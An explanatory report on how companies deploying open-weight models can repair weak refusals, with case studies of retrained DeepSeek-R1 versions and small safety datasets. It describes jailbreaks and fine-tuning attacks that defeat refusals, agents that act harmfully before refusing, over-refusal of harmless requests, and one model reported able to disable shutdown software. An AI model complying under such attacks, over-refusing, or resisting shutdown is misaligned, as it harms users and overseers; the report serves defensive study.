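# Can downstream deployers restore safety to a model whose refusals are weak?

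## What a deployer can change in a model someone else released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many companies, called deployers, now build products or services on open-weight models that another organisation trained, instead of renting access to a closed one. A deployer inherits the developer's training in declining harmful requests, if there was any.

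Suppose a travel company wants an assistant to answer guests' questions. Its engineers download an open-weight model, run it on rented servers and find that it handles bookings well. But when someone on the team asks for a message that would trick a guest into giving up a card number, the model writes one. The company can ship the assistant anyway, look for another model or try to repair this one. It is unclear whether a repair can work, because the company did not train the model, does not have the training data and may know little about how the developer taught it to refuse.

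Many firms are in this position. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. The committees attributed this to cost, customisation and performance close to the best. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

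Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Rejecting a model can therefore be much harder after launch than before. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so presumably neither can oblige a supplier to fix a fault.

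The committees' chairs worry mainly about dependence on China and less about refusals, and they want American alternatives to these models. They also observe that a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from. A deployer may therefore be trying to fix a model whose history it cannot trace.

### Weights, activations and tokens

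Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses its stored numbers to combine a token's list with those of the tokens before it, then passes on the altered list.

A model's weights are its stored numbers. They stay the same from one request to the next, and a developer can publish them as files. A model can have trillions of weights, also called parameters. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Activations are the lists of numbers that the model alters as it processes a particular text, and they exist only during that processing.

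After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores to probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to e^z. It then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Refusal, a model's declining to help with a request it judges harmful, comes from this same loop. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training the existing model further and adjusting its weights a little at a time, on examples of good behaviour that include refusals of harmful requests. If this goes well, tokens that begin a refusal score higher than tokens that begin an answer when a request resembles those the examples refuse. The files contain no separate list of rules for a deployer to check. Because the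 choice of tokens is partly random, the same model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time.

### Missing refusals and brittle refusals

A model's refusals are weak if they are missing or brittle. They are missing if the model answers direct harmful requests, as the travel company's model does. They are brittle if the model declines those requests but complies under a jailbreak, which is a prompt or conversation built to get past refusals. Brittle refusals are harder to notice than missing ones.

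Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' blind votes, published a test in December 2026 that shows how common missing refusals are. It took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models. The models worked as agents with tools in a sandbox without internet access, and other models graded the results. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard, gives an average compliance rate of about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, while M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied in 44.2% without anyone following up or arguing with it.

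Arena's results also show a problem particular to agents. When a model called a tool first, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model ended with a refusal but had already taken some action. A deployer who reads only the final message would count those cases as safe. This was a preview version of the test, and because it had no human follow-up, it probably understates how much compliance a persistent user would get.

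Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent case of brittle refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. The same model had the second-lowest compliance rate on Arena's leaderboard, 8.4%. The 0.3% and 8.4% figures are not comparable because the two tests used different requests in different settings, but either one alone would make the model look like a cautious choice.

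Results reported under the same benchmark name can measure different weaknesses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a widely used set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives them to the model directly and grades the answers with a different classifier. A model whose refusals fail under attack could do very well on the HELM version and badly on the original.

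The Safety Index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 is meant to cover both weaknesses. It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The firm runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers around them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) restricts the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, for later versions.

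The right repair depends on whether a model's refusals are missing or brittle. A model like M3.1 Flash needs to learn which requests to decline. K3.1 Pro already declines nearly all of them when someone asks plainly, so more plain examples would probably teach it little. A repair could also add the missing refusals but leave them brittle, and a before-and-after comparison that used only direct requests would show this as a complete success.

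### Two error rates

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Its counterpart is over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, which testers report as a share of the harmless requests they tried. Suppose the travel company tries 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on its original model and on two attempted repairs (the figures are invented):

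| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Repair A | 4 | 9 | 4% | 9% |
| Repair B | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

No attacks succeed against Repair B because it refuses everything, including a guest's request to change a booking. Repair A is the only one of the three that the company might ship, but someone still has to decide whether refusing nine in a hundred harmless requests is acceptable. Because a model can block every attack by refusing everything, Artificial Analysis combines refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones in one score, with more weight on refusal.

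Harmless requests only make a good test if they resemble harmful ones, because a model that reacts to the subject alone will then either refuse the harmless request or answer the harmful one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. In an example from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), an analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, and the next request, framed as a training exercise, is for a way to cause one.

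Attack success rates also depend on what the tester counts. In Arena's results, M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, but it complied at least once in five tries on 68.3% of requests. If every run had carried the same independent 44.2% chance, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the failures are concentrated in certain requests. The model never complied on nearly a third of the requests, and on the others it complied in roughly two runs out of three. This is mildly good news for a deployer, who can aim a repair at the subjects where refusals are missing. Across all 15 models, compliance was higher for fraud (18.9%) than for hacking (11.6%).

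Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, measures the share of attempts that succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that rates in the November 2026 contest ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a 0.3% rate gives some protection against a person who tries once but very little against one who tries a thousand times. Nemotron is an American model family, so weak refusals are not limited to the Chinese models that worry Congress.

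### Where a deployer can intervene

A deployer can change the model's weights, its activations, how it chooses tokens, or its input and output text. These options differ mainly in how much access and tooling they require.

The deepest change a deployer can make is to the model's weights. It can do safety fine-tuning, which means training the released weights further on examples of safe behaviour, or apply a weight patch, which is an edit computed and written into the weights without training. Both need the weight files and a licence that permits changes. Fine-tuning also needs suitable examples and a lot of memory. Three trillion weights at one byte each fill about three terabytes before training begins. Training all of them takes several times as much, because the usual methods also store, for every weight, the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Most deployers would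 choose a smaller model, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, which can keep the cost modest. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that each round of safety training on Nemotron took only a small amount of computing power, though Scale sells this service. A weight patch avoids the training run, but someone still has to run the model on sample requests to work out what to edit. After either change, the model usually costs about as much to run as before.

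A deployer can read or change a model's activations only while the model is running. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations. The deployer has to run the model on machines it controls, with software that exposes the layers, because the ordinary interfaces for rented models don't give access to them. Steering adds very little computation. Most of the effort goes into finding a vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests without affecting its other answers. A deployer can also read activations without altering them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is working with NVIDIA on a monitor that checks activations for signs of harmful intent, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese report on NVIDIA's safety tools.

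Constrained decoding acts one step later, by changing or restricting which tokens the model may choose as it writes. It requires the model's scores for possible next tokens. A deployer that runs its own server has all of these scores, while rented services tend to expose a few or none. Blocking a fixed list of tokens takes almost no extra compute, but methods that run a second model at every step add that model's compute to each token.

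A deployer can change the text going into or out of a model without access to its internals, so a company that rents a closed model can do this too. The simplest method is to put a standing instruction before each user's message. A stronger one is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or disallowed. The classifier requires extra computing on every message and adds delay, since a classifier that checks answers must either hold the text back or cut it off partway. On a network with no outside connection, like those some defence agencies use, the deployer also has to host the classifier itself.

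A deployer can combine these measures, and the industry has begun to package them. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance that *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced as a shared list of risks with evaluations and controls. In December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring a model's risks, training it further and then measuring again.

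### Who might attack, and with what access

A user of the hosted service can only send text and read the replies. To get a harmful answer, they must get past every repair the deployer has made, wherever it was made. Their main advantage is that they can keep trying, though the deployer can log their attempts and close their accounts.

Some deployers let business customers fine-tune the model on their own data, which can change the weights the deployer trained to restore refusals. Fine-tuning to remove refusals is called a fine-tuning attack, but a customer with innocent data may also weaken refusals by accident. A classifier around the model stays in place for as long as the deployer runs the service. A steering vector may lose its effect because the deployer computed it for the weights as they were before the customer's fine-tuning.

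A deployer's safeguards do not affect anyone who downloads the original weights from the developer. The developer's built-in refusals also give limited protection against these users. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that stripping the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Developers can also try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model, and Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's capacity for offensive hacking. A deployer cannot remove abilities from copies it does not hold.

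Repair can protect a deployer's users and data even though anyone determined can fetch the unrepaired model. For some harms it is largely pointless, because it will not keep a capable group from using weights that are already public. But most people who use a travel company's assistant will never run a model with trillions of parameters, and some of them are children or are in distress. The assistant also has access that a downloaded copy lacks. If the company has connected it to booking records and payment systems, a user who gets it to help with fraud can reach other guests' data.

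## Three companies retrain DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Many companies adopted it because it was cheap and did well at mathematics and coding. By the end of September, Microsoft, Huawei and the telecoms company China Unicom had each published versions they had trained further for safety.

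*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model, rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rates it higher when the company's risk control system is added. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that system. DeepSeek addressed this gap in a December 2026 policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that when the company plans to release a model as open weights, it now tests the model without the safeguards of its hosted service.

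Outside testers got worse results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 HarmBench requests on R1 and got harmful answers to all of them.

All three companies used supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a request with the answer that the trainer wants. Training reduces the loss

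−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request, yₜ is token number t of the wanted answer, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that token. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. For a reasoning model the wanted text includes a chain of thought, so the examples also show how to think through a doubtful request. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, and only testing can show whether the refusals carry over to requests that someone words differently.

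### Microsoft's 460,000 examples

Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. The model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, lists as training data about 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed on "topics with reported biases". The multilingual examples presumably cover the political subjects that R1 avoids, since one of Microsoft's aims was to make the model discuss them. If so, about three quarters of the examples trained R1 to answer more questions, and at most a quarter trained it to refuse.

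Microsoft took only the questions from these sets, ran them through R1, and trained on the reasoning and answers that R1 produced. This avoids having to write many answers by hand, but a model with weak refusals is an unlikely source of good refusals to train on. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that training directly on R1's safe answers did little for safety. The paper traces the problem to five risky patterns in the data and reports large improvements after addressing them. Microsoft's results were better than that finding would predict, so Microsoft may have filtered or guided R1's answers in a way the card doesn't describe.

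Microsoft tested three models for harm on 320 HarmBench requests: the original R1, its own retrained version, and R1-1776, which the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The table gives attack success rates for the final answers. The number of requests in each category can be calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Requests | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
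| Copyright | 80 | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 18.9% | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Harassment | 21 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| All | 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

The retraining more than halved the number of harmful answers, from 141 to 67, but 39 of the 74 eliminated were breaches of copyright. Without the copyright requests, the rate of harmful answers falls from 34% to 19%, a smaller but still real improvement. R1 gave harmful answers to 27 of the 52 cybercrime requests and MAI-DS-R1 to 20, so the overall figure overstates the benefit for a deployer worried about hacking.

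R1-1776 gave 13 more harmful answers than R1. The difference could be chance, but eight of the 13 were in misinformation, the category closest to politics. Training a model to stop avoiding political questions may also make it more likely to write political falsehoods.

Microsoft also graded the chains of thought separately from the answers, which matters if a deployer shows users both. On chemical and biological requests, R1's reasoning was harmful 50.0% of the time and its answers 35.7%, so in some cases R1 must have produced harmful reasoning before giving a safe answer. For MAI-DS-R1, the figures were 16.7% for reasoning and 14.3% for answers.

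The model kept its abilities after retraining. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 86.7% to 87.0%, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stayed at 73.3%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 53.1% to 63.2%. Safety examples would not normally make a model better at programming. The score may have risen because Microsoft capped answers at 8,000 tokens in that test, so a model that reasons more briefly would finish more often.

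The card describes no tests with jailbreaks or with harmless requests that sound dangerous, so these scores would not reveal brittle refusals or over-refusal. Microsoft warns that adversarial prompts may still work and advises deployers to add content filtering and monitoring, which its Azure cloud service does by default. Microsoft published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so another company could run the model. But the card omits the computing power and training settings, so that company could not repeat the retraining or work out what it cost.

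### Huawei's results on disguised requests

Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe with Zhejiang University in September 2025. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project. Their code repository, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes four stages. The Huawei and Zhejiang team first built a Chinese and English dataset from domestic and foreign laws and "core values", with a safe chain of thought and a safe reply for each request. It trained R1 on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Finally, the team tested the model.

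In principle, reinforcement learning can help with brittle refusals, because the trainer chooses the requests the model trains on and can include disguised ones. The repository does not specify the requests or the scoring.

The results come from Huawei's own announcement. According to *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its Ascend chips and found it "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful requests. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reports 14 harmful categories. When testers disguised the requests, for instance through role-play or encoding, the success rate fell to about 40%. The retraining added refusals the model had lacked, but disguising a request often bypassed them, raising the attack success rate from close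 to 0% to about 60%.

Huawei also announced an overall defence rate of 83%. If this is a weighted average of the two results, plain requests made up about 72% of the test. An even split between plain and disguised requests would have given 70%, and a test with only disguised requests 40%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix. Huawei said its model scored 8% to 15% higher than the original R1 and a large Qwen model under the same conditions. If those are percentage points, the original R1 already blocked at least 68% of the requests, and retraining added at most 15 points.

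Huawei reported that retraining reduced R1's performance by less than 1%. According to Jackson, the tests covered depth of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. None of them measures whether the model refuses harmless requests more often than before.

The team's repository contains only the weights and other files needed to run the model, not the safety dataset, the training code or the detailed scores. The cost of training is hard to estimate from the number of chips because coverage of the announcement does not give the training time. Zhejiang University and Huawei specify at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers for running the model, so a deployer with other hardware would have to work out its own setup.

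### China Unicom's smaller models

Most companies that want their own model cannot easily run R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on examples that R1 had generated. China Unicom's researchers tested all six in Chinese, retrained them and tested them again.

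Distillation had already changed the models' safety. On average, the distilled models were slightly worse than the Qwen and Llama models they came from at recognising risky content and refusing risky questions, but they also gave fewer harmful answers. A deployer could not assume that a distilled model had kept the refusals of either its base model or DeepSeek-R1.

To make the models safer, Zhang and colleagues trained all of each model's weights on about 50,000 examples, roughly a ninth of Microsoft's total. Some examples dealt with subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights. Others were ordinary reasoning problems, included to preserve the models' ability to reason. Later work suggests that far fewer examples may be enough.

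The researchers tested the models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark they had developed earlier. One part has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. The other has risky questions, and measures how often the model refuses and how often its reply is harmful. The paper gives most of the scores for individual models after retraining only in charts, so the ones below for particular model sizes are the scores before retraining plus the gains the researchers state.

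| Parameters | Risk recognised, before | After | Questions refused, before | After | Harmful replies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 59.8% | 59.0% | – | 7.1% | – |
| 7 billion | 66.5% | – | 60.5% | – | 3.0% | – |
| 8 billion | 76.5% | – | 59.4% | – | 3.0% | – |
| 14 billion | 81.9% | 92.7% | 59.4% | – | 1.3% | – |
| 32 billion | 82.1% | – | 62.9% | – | 0.9% | – |
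| 70 billion | 82.6% | – | 55.1% | 66.9% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Average | 74.0% | 83.1% | 59.4% | 66.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The smallest model gained least at recognising risk, 5.3 percentage points, and the 14-billion model gained most, 10.8. The other four gained about 9.6 points on average. Size did not protect a model from weak refusals, though: the largest refused least often before the retraining and improved most. (The paper's introduction puts the average gain in refusals at 17.56 points, but its own averages give 7.56.)

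The number of harmful replies is probably a better guide to safety than the number of refusals. Even after retraining, the models did not refuse about a third of the risky questions, yet fewer than one reply in fifty was harmful. Evidently, many of the questions, especially those about discrimination, can be answered acceptably without refusing. The percentages imply that there were 463 questions, so the average model's harmful replies fell by half, but only from about 14 to seven.

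The refusal questions also cover only two areas, discrimination and what the benchmark calls "violation of values", which includes violence and pornography. Fraud and hacking, the main subjects of the Arena test, do not have their own areas. The researchers chose the training subjects with the same kinds of risk in mind, so the improvement may be smaller on other subjects. They did not report results under jailbreaks or on harmless questions that sound risky.

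Retraining had a mixed effect on reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to a gain of 1.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they ranged from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 5.0. Every model lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and a company that wants a coding assistant might notice the larger losses. China Unicom released the six retrained models, but the paper does not give the computing costs of retraining them.

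### Opposite ideas of a safe answer

Microsoft and Huawei had opposite goals for R1 on political subjects. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, and Huawei counted "politically sensitive content" among the harms its model should block. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions" as an objective, referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

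Microsoft tested R1 and two retrained versions, R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1, with about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 tended to block. R1 answered 30.7% of them, R1-1776 99.1% and MAI-DS-R1 99.3%. The two retrained models differed more in how well their replies dealt with the question, which Microsoft scored from 0 to 4. R1 averaged 1.68, R1-1776 2.76 and MAI-DS-R1 3.62.

Perplexity had pursued only the political half of this goal. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects, built a system to detect them in several languages and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts for training. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human and AI graders looked for evasive or sanitised replies. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence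 might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan without making a financial prediction, while R1-1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

Microsoft and Perplexity treat R1's reply to that question as over-refusal, but R1-1776's reply could count as a safety failure under a test like Huawei's. Microsoft's 99.3% and Huawei's "nearly 100 percent" are therefore partly scores for opposite behaviour, and it would make no sense to average them or use them to rank the two models. The same training method served both aims because the training examples differed.

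This matters to anyone who picks a ready-made "safe" version. If the travel company chose DeepSeek-R1-Safe because it refuses to help with fraud, the assistant might also decline to discuss Taiwan with a guest planning a trip there. MAI-DS-R1 could instead cause problems in China. Microsoft warns that the model's political answers may conflict with local laws and leaves compliance to the operator.

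### When the original developer moves on

A retrained model needs upkeep because people find new jailbreaks, users complain about refusals, and the original developer releases a better model. DeepSeek has no obligation to support other companies' versions of R1, and the companies that made them may lose interest in maintaining them.

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to companies that host models. According to its *MAI DS R1* (2025) page, no provider has served MAI-DS-R1 since December 12, 2025, less than eight months after the model's release. A company that had downloaded the weights could keep using the model, but it would have to host all 671 billion parameters itself, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. It would also have to make any further repairs itself. According to the model's Azure listing, Microsoft last updated it in June 2025.

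DeepSeek-R1-Safe shows little sign of upkeep either. The latest changes in its repository are the original upload and one later edit to the documentation for a move to another hosting site. The team could have continued work elsewhere, but a deployer could not count on a corrected version appearing in the repository.

A company that switches to a newer DeepSeek model has to repeat the fine-tuning, because the repair changed R1's weights and the new model has different ones. The company can reuse the training questions and the tests. The answers are less reusable, at least for a repair like Microsoft's, because they contain R1's own reasoning and could make a better model reason more like R1, so someone would have to generate and check new ones. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work in this way for MAI-DS-R1 or DeepSeek-R1-Safe, because they lack much of the data.

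Restoring safety to a model is easier if its developer takes part. In 2026, Scale AI safety-trained Nemotron with NVIDIA, which makes the model and could apply the lessons to the next release. Microsoft, Huawei and China Unicom reported no such arrangement with DeepSeek.

Newer models may also need less repair. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. The policy that Liu describes commits DeepSeek to testing future open-weight models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, but not for ordinary fraud. The travel company would still have to test each new model for fraud, and might have to retrain any that failed.

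## Small safety datasets for reasoning models

Microsoft retrained R1 on about 460,000 examples, and China Unicom used about 50,000 for its smaller models. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000, and most of the work went into choosing them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards, so almost any deployer could use the method.

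### From 530,000 prompts to 1,000 examples

The team first collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public sources. People wrote some of them, language models wrote others, and the rest came from templates. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961 prompts.

Next, the team wrote a policy with rules for how to respond to each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the prompts into the categories. DeepSeek-R1 then received each prompt with the matching policy and wrote a chain of thought applying it, followed by an answer. For a request to write an email that tricks someone into revealing bank details, the chain of thought cites the privacy rule that requires a refusal, and the answer refuses.

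GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and led to the answer. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, scored 10 on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the team repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard score, p_s × p_c, where p_s is the share of remaining examples from the same source and p_c the share in the same category. The score was zero if either share was below average.

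The finished examples leave out the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the right rule from the prompt alone. Training is supervised fine-tuning with the same loss as for the companies' versions of R1. Averaged over N examples and split into the chain of thought rᵢ and the answer aᵢ that follow each prompt xᵢ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [log p(rᵢ | xᵢ) + log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, rᵢ)],

where θ stands for the model's weights. A refusal is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so most of the tokens that the model trains on are reasoning. Five passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128 come to only about 40 updates of the weights.

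### What STAR-1 gained and lost

Wang and colleagues trained five of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table shows the share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe, averaged over four benchmarks, and the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge.

| Parameters | Safe replies, before | After | Reasoning accuracy, before | After |
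|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40 percentage points and reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1. The differences in reasoning between models are too small to trust. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one extra mistake lowers a model's average by two thirds of a point.

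The chains of thought mattered most for small models. Trained on the same prompts and answers but without the chains of thought, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave safe replies only 54.1% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter model still reached 89.5%. Ordinary chat models, which don't reason before answering, did better without the chains of thought, so a deployer repairing one of those would probably do better to leave them out.

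The scoring step also seems to have helped. Training on lower-scoring examples gave the two smallest models safety rates about 12 points lower. SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning doesn't cite written policies, brought the same two models to a safety rate of only about 71%, even with 40,000 examples.

The retrained models refused too much, though. The two tested on XSTest declined about 31% of its harmless questions. The team then had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the harmful prompts and added up to 915 of these to the training data. Over-refusal fell to about 22%, but the safety rate also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

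### RealSafe-R1 and its parent's reasoning

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained the same family of distilled models on 15,000 examples. They wanted the safety data to resemble the text that the models already produced, so they too had the full DeepSeek-R1 write it. The distilled models had originally learned to reason from R1's output.

R1 was a doubtful teacher here, as it was for Microsoft, but the researchers noticed that it often identified a risk in its chain of thought and then complied anyway. They added an instruction to refuse explicitly when a risk was clear, and kept only the explicit refusals. They preferred this to written policies because R1, when given policies, sometimes justified putting a harmful request in a less restricted category. STAR-1's strict scoring presumably removed many such examples.

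Reasoning held up well. The paper's overall average includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every model improved. Without it, the changes in the models' averages range from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.2. Coding scores fell for all five models, by up to 3.6 points.

The training made the models worse at handling harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 8.4% of XSTest's harmless questions before the training and 88.8% afterwards, while the 32-billion model's rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call this "a slight increase", which is hard to accept for the smaller models. The training set had no harmless prompts, so nothing in it rewarded answering them. A travel company that used the 7-billion version could expect it to refuse many guests' innocent questions about theft or medicine.

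### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when its safety is restored. They followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model through two stages of training. Other researchers had already trained it to reason, producing s1.1-32B. Huang's team then trained two versions of s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 safety examples. One version used DirectRefusal, which pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other used SafeChain examples with long chains of thought.

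| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on reasoned refusals lowered it by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the test questions. Huang and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the "safety tax" and concluded that it seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Most deployers are in that position, because the developer finishes the reasoning training before releasing the weights. The test used only direct harmful questions, so the figures do not cover jailbreaks.

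STAR-1's loss of 1.1 points is small, but other teams measured larger losses with the same data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured losses of 2.5 to 4.7 points on three of the distilled R1 models. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured a loss of 17.1 points on s1.1-7B. They used a learning rate five times that of Wang's team and cut off the model's output at 5,000 tokens during testing. Either choice, or the different model, could explain part of the gap. A published figure for the tax may therefore not hold for a deployer's own model and settings.

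### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the tax came from training a model on text written by another model. If a model already gives a text a high probability, the loss on it is low, so training tends to change the weights less. Text in an unfamiliar style would cause larger changes, including some unrelated to safety.

Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the target model rewrite each safe chain of thought, and then the answer, in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original text. Fine-tuning then uses the same loss as before. The team tested DGR on s1.1-7B with three datasets, including R1-ACT, whose examples follow fixed steps to assess whether a request is harmful.

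| Training data | Reasoning accuracy, original data | Rewritten | Safe replies, original data | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

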